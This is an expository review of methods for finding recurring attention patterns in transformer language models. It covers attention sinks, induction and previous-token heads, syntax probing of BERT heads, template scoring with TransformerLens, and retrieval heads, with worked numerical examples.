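# Automated discovery of recurring attention patterns in transformer language models

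## Attention heads, attention maps and what it means for a pattern to recur

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. On every input, each head produces an attention map, a table of weights in which each row shows how much one token draws from each token it can attend to. The same patterns appear in many of these maps. Researchers studying how transformers work internally first found them by eye, and now also use algorithms because a model can have more than a thousand heads. They then have to establish whether a pattern found by an algorithm matters to what the model does.

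### How a head computes its map

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the computation its standard form. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the scores determine the weights. With the causal mask written as a matrix M, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write it, the map A is

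$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

Q and K hold the queries and keys, one row per token, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their sum, so the weights in a row sum to 1. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when d_k is large, such scores would leave softmax with gradients too small to learn from. The mask M is 0 where the row's token may attend to another token and −∞ where it may not. In a left-to-right model, the mask blocks every later token.

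Take a head with four-entry keys and a five-token text that opens with a start marker:

| Token | Query | Key | → start | → the | → cat | → sat | → down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (4,0,0,0) | (0,1,0,0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (0,4,2,0) | (2,0,1,0) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | (2,0,2,0) | (1,0,0,1) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0 |
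| down | (0,0,2,6) | (2,0,2,0) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

For "sat", the dot products with the five keys are 4, 0, 6, 2 and 8. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0, 3, 1 and 4. The highest score belongs to "down", which comes after "sat", so the mask replaces that score with −∞. The exponentials of the other four are 7.39, 1, 20.09 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 31.19, gives the weights in the row. From the second row on, the largest weight lies one step left of the diagonal, which makes this a previous-token head.

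### Where a head attends and what it copies

The map covers only half of what a head does. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged the formula to separate the halves. Leaving out the scaling and the mask, and writing x for the token vectors, a head adds the following to the vector of token i:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x)$$

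W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O turns the head's result back into a full-sized vector. W_Q and W_K affect the head only through their product W_QᵀW_K, the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. W_O and W_V affect it only through W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those tokens. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what the head copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the attending token is "in" or "at".

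It also means that a large weight can have a small effect. In the example, "the" gives 0.88 of its attention to the start marker and 0.12 to itself. Suppose the marker's value vector has length 0.1 and the value vector of "the" has length 2. The marker then contributes a vector of length 0.088 and "the" contributes one of length 0.24, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted value-weighted maps, which multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended token. These maps still don't show how much the head affects the model's output, because another head may copy the same information or later layers may not use what this head adds.

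In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) zeroed single attention heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and reran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline when they removed a head that attends mostly to the start marker. Removing heads that attend little to it had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### The common shapes

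Four idealised maps cover much of what researchers report. Each x marks where a row's weight goes, shared equally if there are several.

```
previous token       vertical stripe      block                induction
   a b c d e f          a b c d e f          a b c d e f          a b c a b c
a  x . . . . .       a  x . . . . .       a  x . . . . .       a  x . . . . .
b  x . . . . .       b  x . . . . .       b  x x . . . .       b  x . . . . .
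c  . x . . . .       c  x . . . . .       c  x x x . . .       c  x . . . . .
d  . . x . . .       d  x . . . . .       d  . . . x . .       a  . x . . . .
e  . . . x . .       e  x . . . . .       e  . . . x x .       b  . . x . . .
f  . . . . x .       f  x . . . . .       f  . . . x x x       c  . . . x . .
```

The attention map of a previous-token head has a diagonal one step below the main one. A vertical stripe appears when all rows have high weights for the same token, which may be the first token, a rare word or a punctuation mark. Blocks appear when tokens attend within their own segment, here two sentences of three tokens each. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) showed block patterns in BERT, an older model without a causal mask. One head attended within each of two sentences, and another attended from each sentence to the other. The first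 taxonomy of BERT maps used much the same shapes. Real maps mix these shapes, and the worked example has both a diagonal and a faint stripe on the start marker.

The fourth shape appears only when text repeats. When an induction head sees a token again, it attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next, so after "A B … A" it promotes B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined the type by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Using random tokens rules out a head that merely attends to words that would plausibly come next. When a sequence of length n repeats, the head's weights fall on a diagonal n − 1 steps below the main one (two steps in the sketch). Where there is nothing to match, the head attends to the first token.

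Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour together. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about A into the position of B. The induction head's key at that position then encodes that the preceding token was A, and the query from the second A matches it. The induction head's attention map shows the attention to B, but not that the query matched information about A.

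The definition of an induction head also has two parts, attending and copying, and the offset diagonal is evidence only of attending. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026, *HeadVis*) found a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound, where a literal induction head would match the token, but its OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

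### Attention sinks

The most common stripe is on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon and traced it to softmax. Because each row must sum to 1, a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first one. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. The meaning of the first tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four.

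Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received on average more than 0.3 of the attention in 64-token sequences. By that measure, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B had a sink. On random tokens the figures were still 70% and 91%, so a stripe in an attention map may not depend on the text. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that in GPT-2 small, across most layers, the first position received 0.563 of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text. Replacing that position's positional encoding with the second position's cut the figure to 0.017, while erasing the first token's embedding left it at 0.561.

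The sink's function is less settled. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats it as a gate. If the first token's value vector is close to zero and the token receives weight s, the head's output is roughly (1 − s) times a weighted average of the other values, so a large s nearly switches the head off. Consistent with this, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink by its high attention despite low information. *BOS Summary* (2026), however, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output. Applying a threshold to the attention weights cannot distinguish between these accounts.

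The sink also varies with a model's design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) removed it by adding a gate to each head's output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the first token's share of attention in that work fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin did not reproduce the drop in their own models, which had about one million parameters. They also note that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a recent large model, use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and so has no softmax map to scan. Other new designs still have the stripe. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a dedicated learned sink and found that the first token remained the main sink in several heads.

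For pattern discovery, the sink is mainly a measurement problem, because it makes different heads look similar. If two heads each give 0.9 of a row to the first token but give the remaining 0.1 to different tokens, the cosine similarity of their rows is 0.99. It falls to 0 when the first column is dropped. Two heads at GPT-2 small's average first-token weight of 0.563 would still place more than half their weight on the same token, even if they agreed on nothing else.

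The usual measures all count this agreement as similarity. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compared heads by matrix norm, correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between probability distributions). *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) used total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two rows, and found surprisingly similar maps in different layers. It also proved that random heads would have low similarity, but heads can exceed that baseline as easily by sharing a stripe as by sharing a behaviour. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reported similar column-shaped maps in nearly all heads of the last layers it examined. Researchers can change which maps count as similar by dropping the sink column and rescaling the rows, weighting the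 maps by value vectors, or taking logarithms so that small weights count for more.

### Why the search needs algorithms

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). A patient researcher can look at all of them on a few sentences. StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, produces 720, 1,152 or 1,920 maps per input, depending on the model's size (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*). A thousand inputs to the largest model produce 1.92 million maps, which would take more than 5,000 hours to look through at ten seconds each.

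Examining only a handful of inputs does not solve this problem. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour across the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Katzy and colleagues add that manual inspection and hand-written rules may miss patterns that nobody thought to define.

### Recurrence and use

A study of attention maps can make two claims. The first is that a pattern recurs, meaning that the same shape or rule appears across inputs, heads or models more often than expected under a stated alternative. The second is that the model uses the pattern, meaning that the model's output would change if the pattern were absent. Neither claim implies the other. The attention sink recurs almost everywhere, yet Sok and colleagues could remove single heads dominated by it with almost no loss in performance. A head that responds to one rare construction may be essential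 there but barely affect an average over many maps.

A claim that a model uses an attention pattern must also specify whether it depends on particular heads or on the tokens they attend to. No single head in Sok and colleagues' test was necessary, but the streaming experiment shows that the first tokens were. The same pattern can also have different causes in different models. Ran-Milo and colleagues identified three components that together create the sink in GPT-2, but noted that sinks also appear in models lacking any one of them.

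Several methods can provide evidence that a pattern recurs or that the model uses it. People can label maps by hand or compare them with parsed sentences. Template scores measure how closely a head's maps fit a predefined pattern, clustering groups heads without labels, and a neural network trained on maps can learn its own description of them. A synthesized program goes further and predicts where a head will attend on new text. These methods mainly provide evidence of recurrence, and statistical tests and null comparisons check whether it exceeds what chance, random tokens or an untrained model would produce. The most direct evidence of use comes from interventions such as ablation, in which researchers change the model and measure the result. Manual analysis of a single head, through examples, tailored inputs and its internal computation, can provide evidence of both recurrence and use,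 but only for a few heads at a time.

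## Human labels: annotated maps and parsed sentences

Early attempts to automate the search for attention patterns, most of them on BERT, relied on human judgement. Some researchers labelled the shapes of a few attention maps by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Others took sentences in which the grammatical links between words were already marked and checked whether a head attended along those links.

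### Sorting maps by shape

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) examined attention maps from a version of BERT with 144 heads and defined five classes. "Vertical", "diagonal" and "block" maps have the stripes, diagonals and blocks described earlier. The stripes fall mainly on the special markers that BERT's input format adds at the start of a text and after each sentence, and a diagonal can show attention to either the next token or the previous one. "Vertical+diagonal" maps combine stripes and diagonals. Maps with no distinct structure went into a "heterogeneous" class, so every map had a label.

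They then labelled by hand about 400 maps from copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on language-understanding tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. On these labels they trained a network with eight convolutional layers, a standard design for classifying images, which reached an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of a class's maps that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Kovaleva and colleagues ran the network on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven tasks, or up to 144,000 maps per task. It classed 32% of the maps as heterogeneous for one paraphrase dataset and 61% for a dataset of question pairs. The other four shapes recurred across heads and tasks.

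The F1 score is weak support for those percentages. Kovaleva and colleagues report it for "the annotated dataset" and describe no held-out maps, so it may partly measure how well the network fitted its training examples. They also report only one score for all five classes, and the network could have done badly on a rare class. Vertical maps made up 30% of the labelled set, which leaves about 280 maps for the other four classes.

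They also don't report whether two people would give the same map the same label. People are most likely to disagree at the boundaries between labels, for instance over how faint a stripe can be before a vertical+diagonal map counts as diagonal. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether 0.86 is close to the best that these labels allow.

Even a classifier that did equally well on new maps would distort the percentages. Suppose it correctly labels 86% of heterogeneous maps but also labels 14% of the others as heterogeneous. A task with a true share of 20% would then appear to have 28%, and one with a true share of 60% would appear to have 57%.

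Each map gets a single label, so the percentages count maps, although Kovaleva and colleagues discuss them as percentages of heads. One head can produce a diagonal map on one input and a heterogeneous map on the next. The labels also don't show which words a weight connects. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, their candidates had diagonal maps. The researchers could not tell a grammatical head from one that attends to the next or previous token, because related words in English are often neighbours.

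This makes the large leftover class, "heterogeneous", hard to interpret. Kovaleva and colleagues treated its share as an upper bound on the share of heads that might capture structure beyond neighbouring tokens and separators. But *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs while most other words attend to a separator marker. On a sentence with one direct object, that head's map would be almost entirely a vertical stripe, and an annotator would probably label it vertical. The true share could therefore be higher than the bound. It could also be much lower, since the heterogeneous class may contain noise as well as regular patterns that nobody had named.

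How much remains unclassified also depends on the list of categories. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) matched the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most when a head was removed to a list of named patterns. By the end of training, the list accounted for almost all of these tokens for every head, in some cases only after further manual inspection. According to the paper, a pattern missing from the list could explain the rest.

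### Grammar as the answer key

The second design puts the labels on the text. Dependency grammar links each word to a parent, such as an object to its verb or a determiner like "the" to its noun. Clark and colleagues used *Wall Street Journal* articles with these links annotated. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from it as the attention head's prediction, ignoring BERT's special markers. Where BERT had split a word into several tokens, they summed the attention going to those tokens and averaged the attention coming from them. They tested predictions from word to parent and from parent to word.

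They compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at whichever distance works best for the relation being tested. In "The chef tasted the hot soup", picking the next word finds the parent of the first "the" but not of the second, whose parent, "soup", is two words away. A head that gets both right must be responding to more than distance.

| Relation | Example (word → parent) | Best head, % correct | Fixed offset, % correct |
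|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | gave **up** → gave | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | **the** hot soup → soup | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | tasted the **soup** → tasted | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | **was** eaten → eaten | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | **her** soup → soup | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | on the **table** → on | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | **tomato** soup → soup | 70.4 | 70.2 |
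| Subject | the **chef** tasted → tasted | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A particle usually follows its verb directly, so guessing the previous word is already right 91.4% of the time. Without this baseline, the particle head would look like the best discovery. The determiner and direct-object heads gain 43 and 47 points over the baseline, but the head for nouns that modify nouns gains only 0.2, and no single head does well across all relations.

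In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured what share of each GPT-2 small head's attention connects grammatically related tokens, leaving out attention to the first token. The highest share, 42%, belonged to a previous-token head. In their texts, 42% of neighbouring tokens were grammatically related, so the head could reach its score without any sensitivity to grammar.

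An untrained model is a much easier baseline to beat than a fixed offset. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on a larger BERT with 384 heads, ignoring the direction of each link. For direct objects, the best head scored 86.4%, against 12.9% for the best head in a BERT with random weights and 40.5% for a fixed offset. For adjectives that modify nouns, the figures were 84.0%, 11.1% and 78.7%. Both heads far outperform the untrained model, but only the direct-object head is far ahead of the fixed offset. They also tried to build whole parse trees from the attention weights of single heads, but the results were little better than those of a rule that attaches each word to its neighbour.

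In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on the heads that process the English source sentence in translation models. They called a head syntactic if it beat the baseline, the best fixed offset, by at least 10%, and positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. In English–Russian models trained on a standard translation dataset, the best head at finding a verb's subject scored 45%, against a baseline of 35%. In those trained on film subtitles, it scored 77% against 45%. They suggest that subtitles demand more attention to subjects because they contain many more first- and second-person ones. The reference labels came from an automatic parser, so its mistakes can lower or raise the heads' scores.

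Heads and grammatical categories do not match one to one. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) observed that a head often captures only a subtype of a relation, and so combined several heads to cover the whole relation. According to the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a single relation can be split across many heads, and many heads can also share the same function. The survey lists estimates ranging from 0% to 46% for the share of heads that are syntactic, though the studies used different models and criteria.

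The annotation conventions can also be arbitrary. In possessives such as "the chef's soup", one BERT head picks out "'s" where the treebank marks "chef". Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct, which is reasonable, but they changed the labels they scored against after seeing what the head did.

To measure what the heads capture jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads together with word embeddings, which are vectors that encode word meanings. The classifier found the right parent for 77% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head, but it had also learned from annotated sentences how to combine the heads.

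### Turning observations into rules

*Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check a pattern that a person has noticed and then build it into a model. The researchers began with BERT-based models for two tasks: choosing the sentences that best summarise an article, and finding where a text changes topic. They used a gradient-based score to pick the three most important heads in each layer. People then examined those heads on five random examples per task, which took less than an hour, and wrote each pattern as a predicate P, a condition that is true or false for any pair of tokens.

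The final check measured how much of a head's attention meets the condition across the whole validation set X:

$$GR(P,h)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}^{(x,h)}\,\mathbb{1}[P(x_i,x_j)]$$

Here α is the weight from token i to token j in head h on text x, |x| is the number of tokens in the text, and the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A head that spreads its attention evenly over ten equally long sentences scores 0.1 for "same sentence" but almost 0 for "previous token", so scores for different patterns are not comparable. Li and colleagues instead compared heads on the same pattern and kept the pattern if at least one head scored more than three standard deviations above the average across heads. This procedure is stricter than sorting maps by shape, because a pattern noticed on five texts also had to hold on texts nobody had inspected.

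In both tasks, they found heads that attend to other occurrences of the same token, to tokens in the same sentence or stretch of text, and to the previous or next token. They then forced some heads in new, smaller models to follow these rules. They fixed the attention map for the previous-token and next-token rules, and blocked attention between different sentences or stretches of text for the same-sentence rule. For the same-token rule, they let a repeated token attend only to its own occurrences and did not restrict tokens that occur once in a text.

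In a model with six layers of eight heads, constraining half the heads raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, from 40.50 to 41.42 on news articles. F1 for topic boundaries rose from 0.671 to 0.727. The rules also improved results on two datasets that were not used to find them. ROUGE-1 rose from 45.86 to 47.11 on one, and F1 rose from 0.353 to 0.421 on the other.

The gain was much smaller in the full BERT summariser. It scored 42.33 on the same news articles, 42.34 with extra attention heads and 42.58 when those heads followed the rules. The extra heads alone barely changed the score, so the added parameters were not the source of the improvement.

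The rules worked best together. In the small summariser, the same-token rule alone added 0.03 points of ROUGE-1 and the same-sentence rule alone added 0.05, but the pair added 0.84. The previous- and next-token rules alone lowered the score by 0.16, so restricting attention does not help in itself. These experiments show that a model can benefit from built-in rules, but they are only indirect evidence about the original BERT models, which might have done just as well without the heads that inspired the rules.

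### Repeating the tests on decoder models

Most current language models are decoders, which read text from left to right under a causal mask. Researchers studying grammar in language models were slow to turn to decoders. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers published up to July 2025. Of these, 59% studied only models that read in both directions (such as BERT), 28% studied only left-to-right models, and 13% studied both.

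Researchers have nonetheless adapted the parsed-sentence test to causal models. In BERT, any two words have two attention weights between them, one in each direction. The causal mask leaves only the weight from the later word to the earlier one, so a word cannot attend to a parent that comes after it. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) therefore takes the largest weight to or from each word.

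This creates a mismatch of scale. The tenth token in a 1,024-token text gives an average weight of 0.1 to each of the ten tokens it attends to, while later tokens give it an average weight of about 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox found that correcting for the mismatch made little difference. In Pythia, a family of decoder models with published training checkpoints, agreement with the parses rose sharply after about 512 million training tokens. Scores on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, rose immediately afterwards.

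*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to what a head copies. The researchers first trained a classifier like that of Clark and colleagues for InternLM2-1.8B, a decoder with 384 heads. It found the right parent for 52% of tokens. This is not directly comparable with BERT's 77%, because the classifier was trained on only 200 short sequences from scientific abstracts, labeled by an automatic parser.

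Ren and colleagues then looked for cases where a head attended mainly to a parent, such as a verb, and used the head's OV circuit to measure how strongly it promoted the related word, such as the verb's object. The score was the related word's share of the total boost that the head gave to earlier tokens. It came close to 0.3 in the strongest heads for subjects and objects, but stayed below 0.1 when they replaced the related word with an arbitrary token, the tenth. About ten heads stood out for objects, and subjects involved more.

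Nobody appears to have repeated the five-class sorting of maps on a decoder. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) comes close by training convolutional networks on attention weights from 64-token texts. But its labels describe how a model memorised the text, and it pools the heads in each layer instead of classifying them individually. Katzy and colleagues trained a vision model on individual decoder maps, but without human labels for their shapes.

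### What a matching label leaves open

A head that matches a label well and beats the distance baseline agrees with a human category on the texts tested. But labels cannot reveal a behaviour that has no category. In the first layer of their translation models, Voita and colleagues found that by far the most important head for the output attends to the rarest words in a sentence. In the subtitle model, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of the sentences where that token was outside the 500 most common. A parse has no label for rarity, and the researchers noticed this behaviour only by looking at maps. In every layer, Li and colleagues likewise found important heads whose patterns they could not interpret.

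Even when a head agrees with a label, the model may not use it. Kovaleva and colleagues tested BERT on 473 short sentences annotated with semantic roles, such as who feels an emotion, and found two heads that tended to link the annotated words. Disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any of their tasks. By contrast, when Voita and colleagues gradually removed heads from their translation models, the positional and syntactic heads were among the last they took out.

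Aoyama and Wilcox instead intervened during training, penalising small GPT-2 models for attending along grammatical links. Stronger penalties led to lower scores on BLiMP. This suggests that such attention helps a model learn grammar, though the penalty may have disrupted other learning too. Such experiments are still a minority, as Graichen and colleagues classify 81% of the work they reviewed as purely observational.

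## Scores for patterns named in advance

Tests for grammar relied on people or parsers to mark the right answers in the test sentences, a step that template scoring avoids. Researchers first define where a head of a given type should attend. They then construct inputs in which that definition gives each token a known target, and average the head's attention to those targets. One run of the model is enough to score every head.

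For a previous-token head, any text will do, because the target is always the token before. An induction head needs text that repeats.

### Scoring an induction head by hand

Take three random tokens, "fig", "oar" and "zinc", repeat them once and put a start marker in front. At the second "fig", an induction head should attend to the first "oar", which followed "fig" last time. At the second "oar" its target is the first "zinc", and at the second "zinc" it is the second "fig". The last three rows of a head's attention map might look like this, with the targets in bold:

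| Attending token | start | fig | oar | zinc | fig | oar | zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| second fig | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| second oar | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.80** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| second zinc | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.45** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The head's prefix-matching score is the average of the three bold weights, (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.65. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the general formula for n random tokens repeated once:

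$$\text{prefix matching}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A^{(h)}_{i,\,i-(n-1)}$$

The random tokens are numbered from 1 to 2n, and A is the weight from token i to the token n − 1 places before it. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.17 in the example, but about 0.014 when n is 50, a common choice.

The same input can test for other patterns. Moving every target one column to the left gives the template for a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored four types of head on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Their fourth type, the identity head, attends to the current token itself.

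Random tokens rule out meaning and grammar as other explanations for the pattern. In ordinary text, a head might attend from a second "San" to an earlier "Francisco" just because the two words often occur together. The score also does not depend on what the token embeddings encode, so *What Survives the Reset* (2026) applies the test to models that keep their trained attention layers but receive new embeddings.

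A head can still score well on random tokens by always attending a fixed distance back. In the three-token example, a head that always attends two tokens back would get a perfect score. With 50 tokens, it would have to attend exactly 49 tokens back, which is much less likely to happen by accident. The choice of tokens also matters, because a model may have seen some tokens in its vocabulary too rarely to handle them normally. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore shuffled tokens from real documents in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

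### The original scores and the Induction Mosaic

The method comes from Olsson and colleagues, who studied 34 decoder models. The small models had one to six layers, and six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure prefix matching, they chose 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and repeated them four times after a start marker. They averaged the score over ten such sequences.

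An induction head must also copy the token it attends to, so the researchers added a copying score. The score is based on logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. The researchers used a sequence of 25 random tokens and computed how much a head's output raises each logit compared with the average. They then compared the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1.

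The two scores can differ widely for the same head. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which also helps with translation, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process this head's output before it affects the prediction.

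Some later researchers have dropped the copying score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that nearly all heads copy to some degree, so the score does not cleanly separate out induction heads. This is a good reason not to use copying alone, but it does not show that prefix matching alone is enough. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this while looking for the training examples that promote induction, and found that a probe measuring only prefix matching did worse than one that also measured what the head writes.

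*Induction Mosaic*, an undated web page by Nanda, is the largest published scan by number of models. It scores every head in about 40 open models by its average attention to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and shows the scores in one heatmap per model. The results are evidence that this attention pattern recurs across models, but the page does not include copying scores.

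### How high is high enough

Scores vary continuously, so researchers must choose a cut-off. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that three duplicate-token heads scored far above the rest, but scores for previous-token and induction heads declined gradually. *What Survives the Reset* sets the cut-off at 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads.

The number of induction heads found depends heavily on the criteria. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), roughly 30 heads in Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the total, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required high scores for both matching and copying, and found only seven induction heads among the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The extra requirement probably explains much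 of the difference, although the models are not identical.

A cut-off that looks fixed can also depend on the length of the text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) divides a head's attention to the target by the share the target would get under uniform attention, and requires a ratio of at least 30. A head must therefore give a single target a weight of at least 0.30 in a 100-token text, but only 0.03 in a 1,000-token text.

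### A detector for any template

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, has a module called `transformer_lens.head_detector` that lets researchers test for a pattern of their own. The user supplies a text and a template, which is a matrix the same size as the attention map. The module has built-in templates for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads.

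The detector offers two measures of fit. The default, "mul", takes a template of ones and zeros and gives the share of the head's attention that falls on the ones. The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the attention map and the template in each row, averages these sums over the rows and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores −1.

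If the template contains only ones and zeros, both measures rank heads in the same order. They can disagree when the user predicts how a head divides its attention. For example, if the user predicts 0.2 on token X and 0.8 on token Y in one row, the template for "mul" can only mark both tokens with a 1.

| Head | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Weight elsewhere | "mul" | "abs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
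| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Head P scores higher under "mul" because all its attention falls on the two marked tokens. Head Q scores higher under "abs" because its split is closer to the prediction. The TransformerLens documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for testing a precise account of a head.

The option to ignore the first token can affect a head's score more than the choice of measure does. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to the target and 0.02 elsewhere. Its "mul" score is 0.08, but it rises to 0.80 when the detector ignores the first token. The higher score reflects how the head distributes its remaining attention, but not that this attention is only a tenth of the total.

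### Retrieval heads

Template scoring can also use the model's answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short statement, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the statement answers. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. As the model wrote its answer, they counted a token as copied by a head if the head's largest weight fell on that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is

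$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens that head h copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues tested each model with three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions in each text, for about 600 tests per model. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token.

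The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, so fine-tuning largely preserved these heads. The correlation between model families was below 0.1. Different families could still have the same types of heads, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary and can differ between models.

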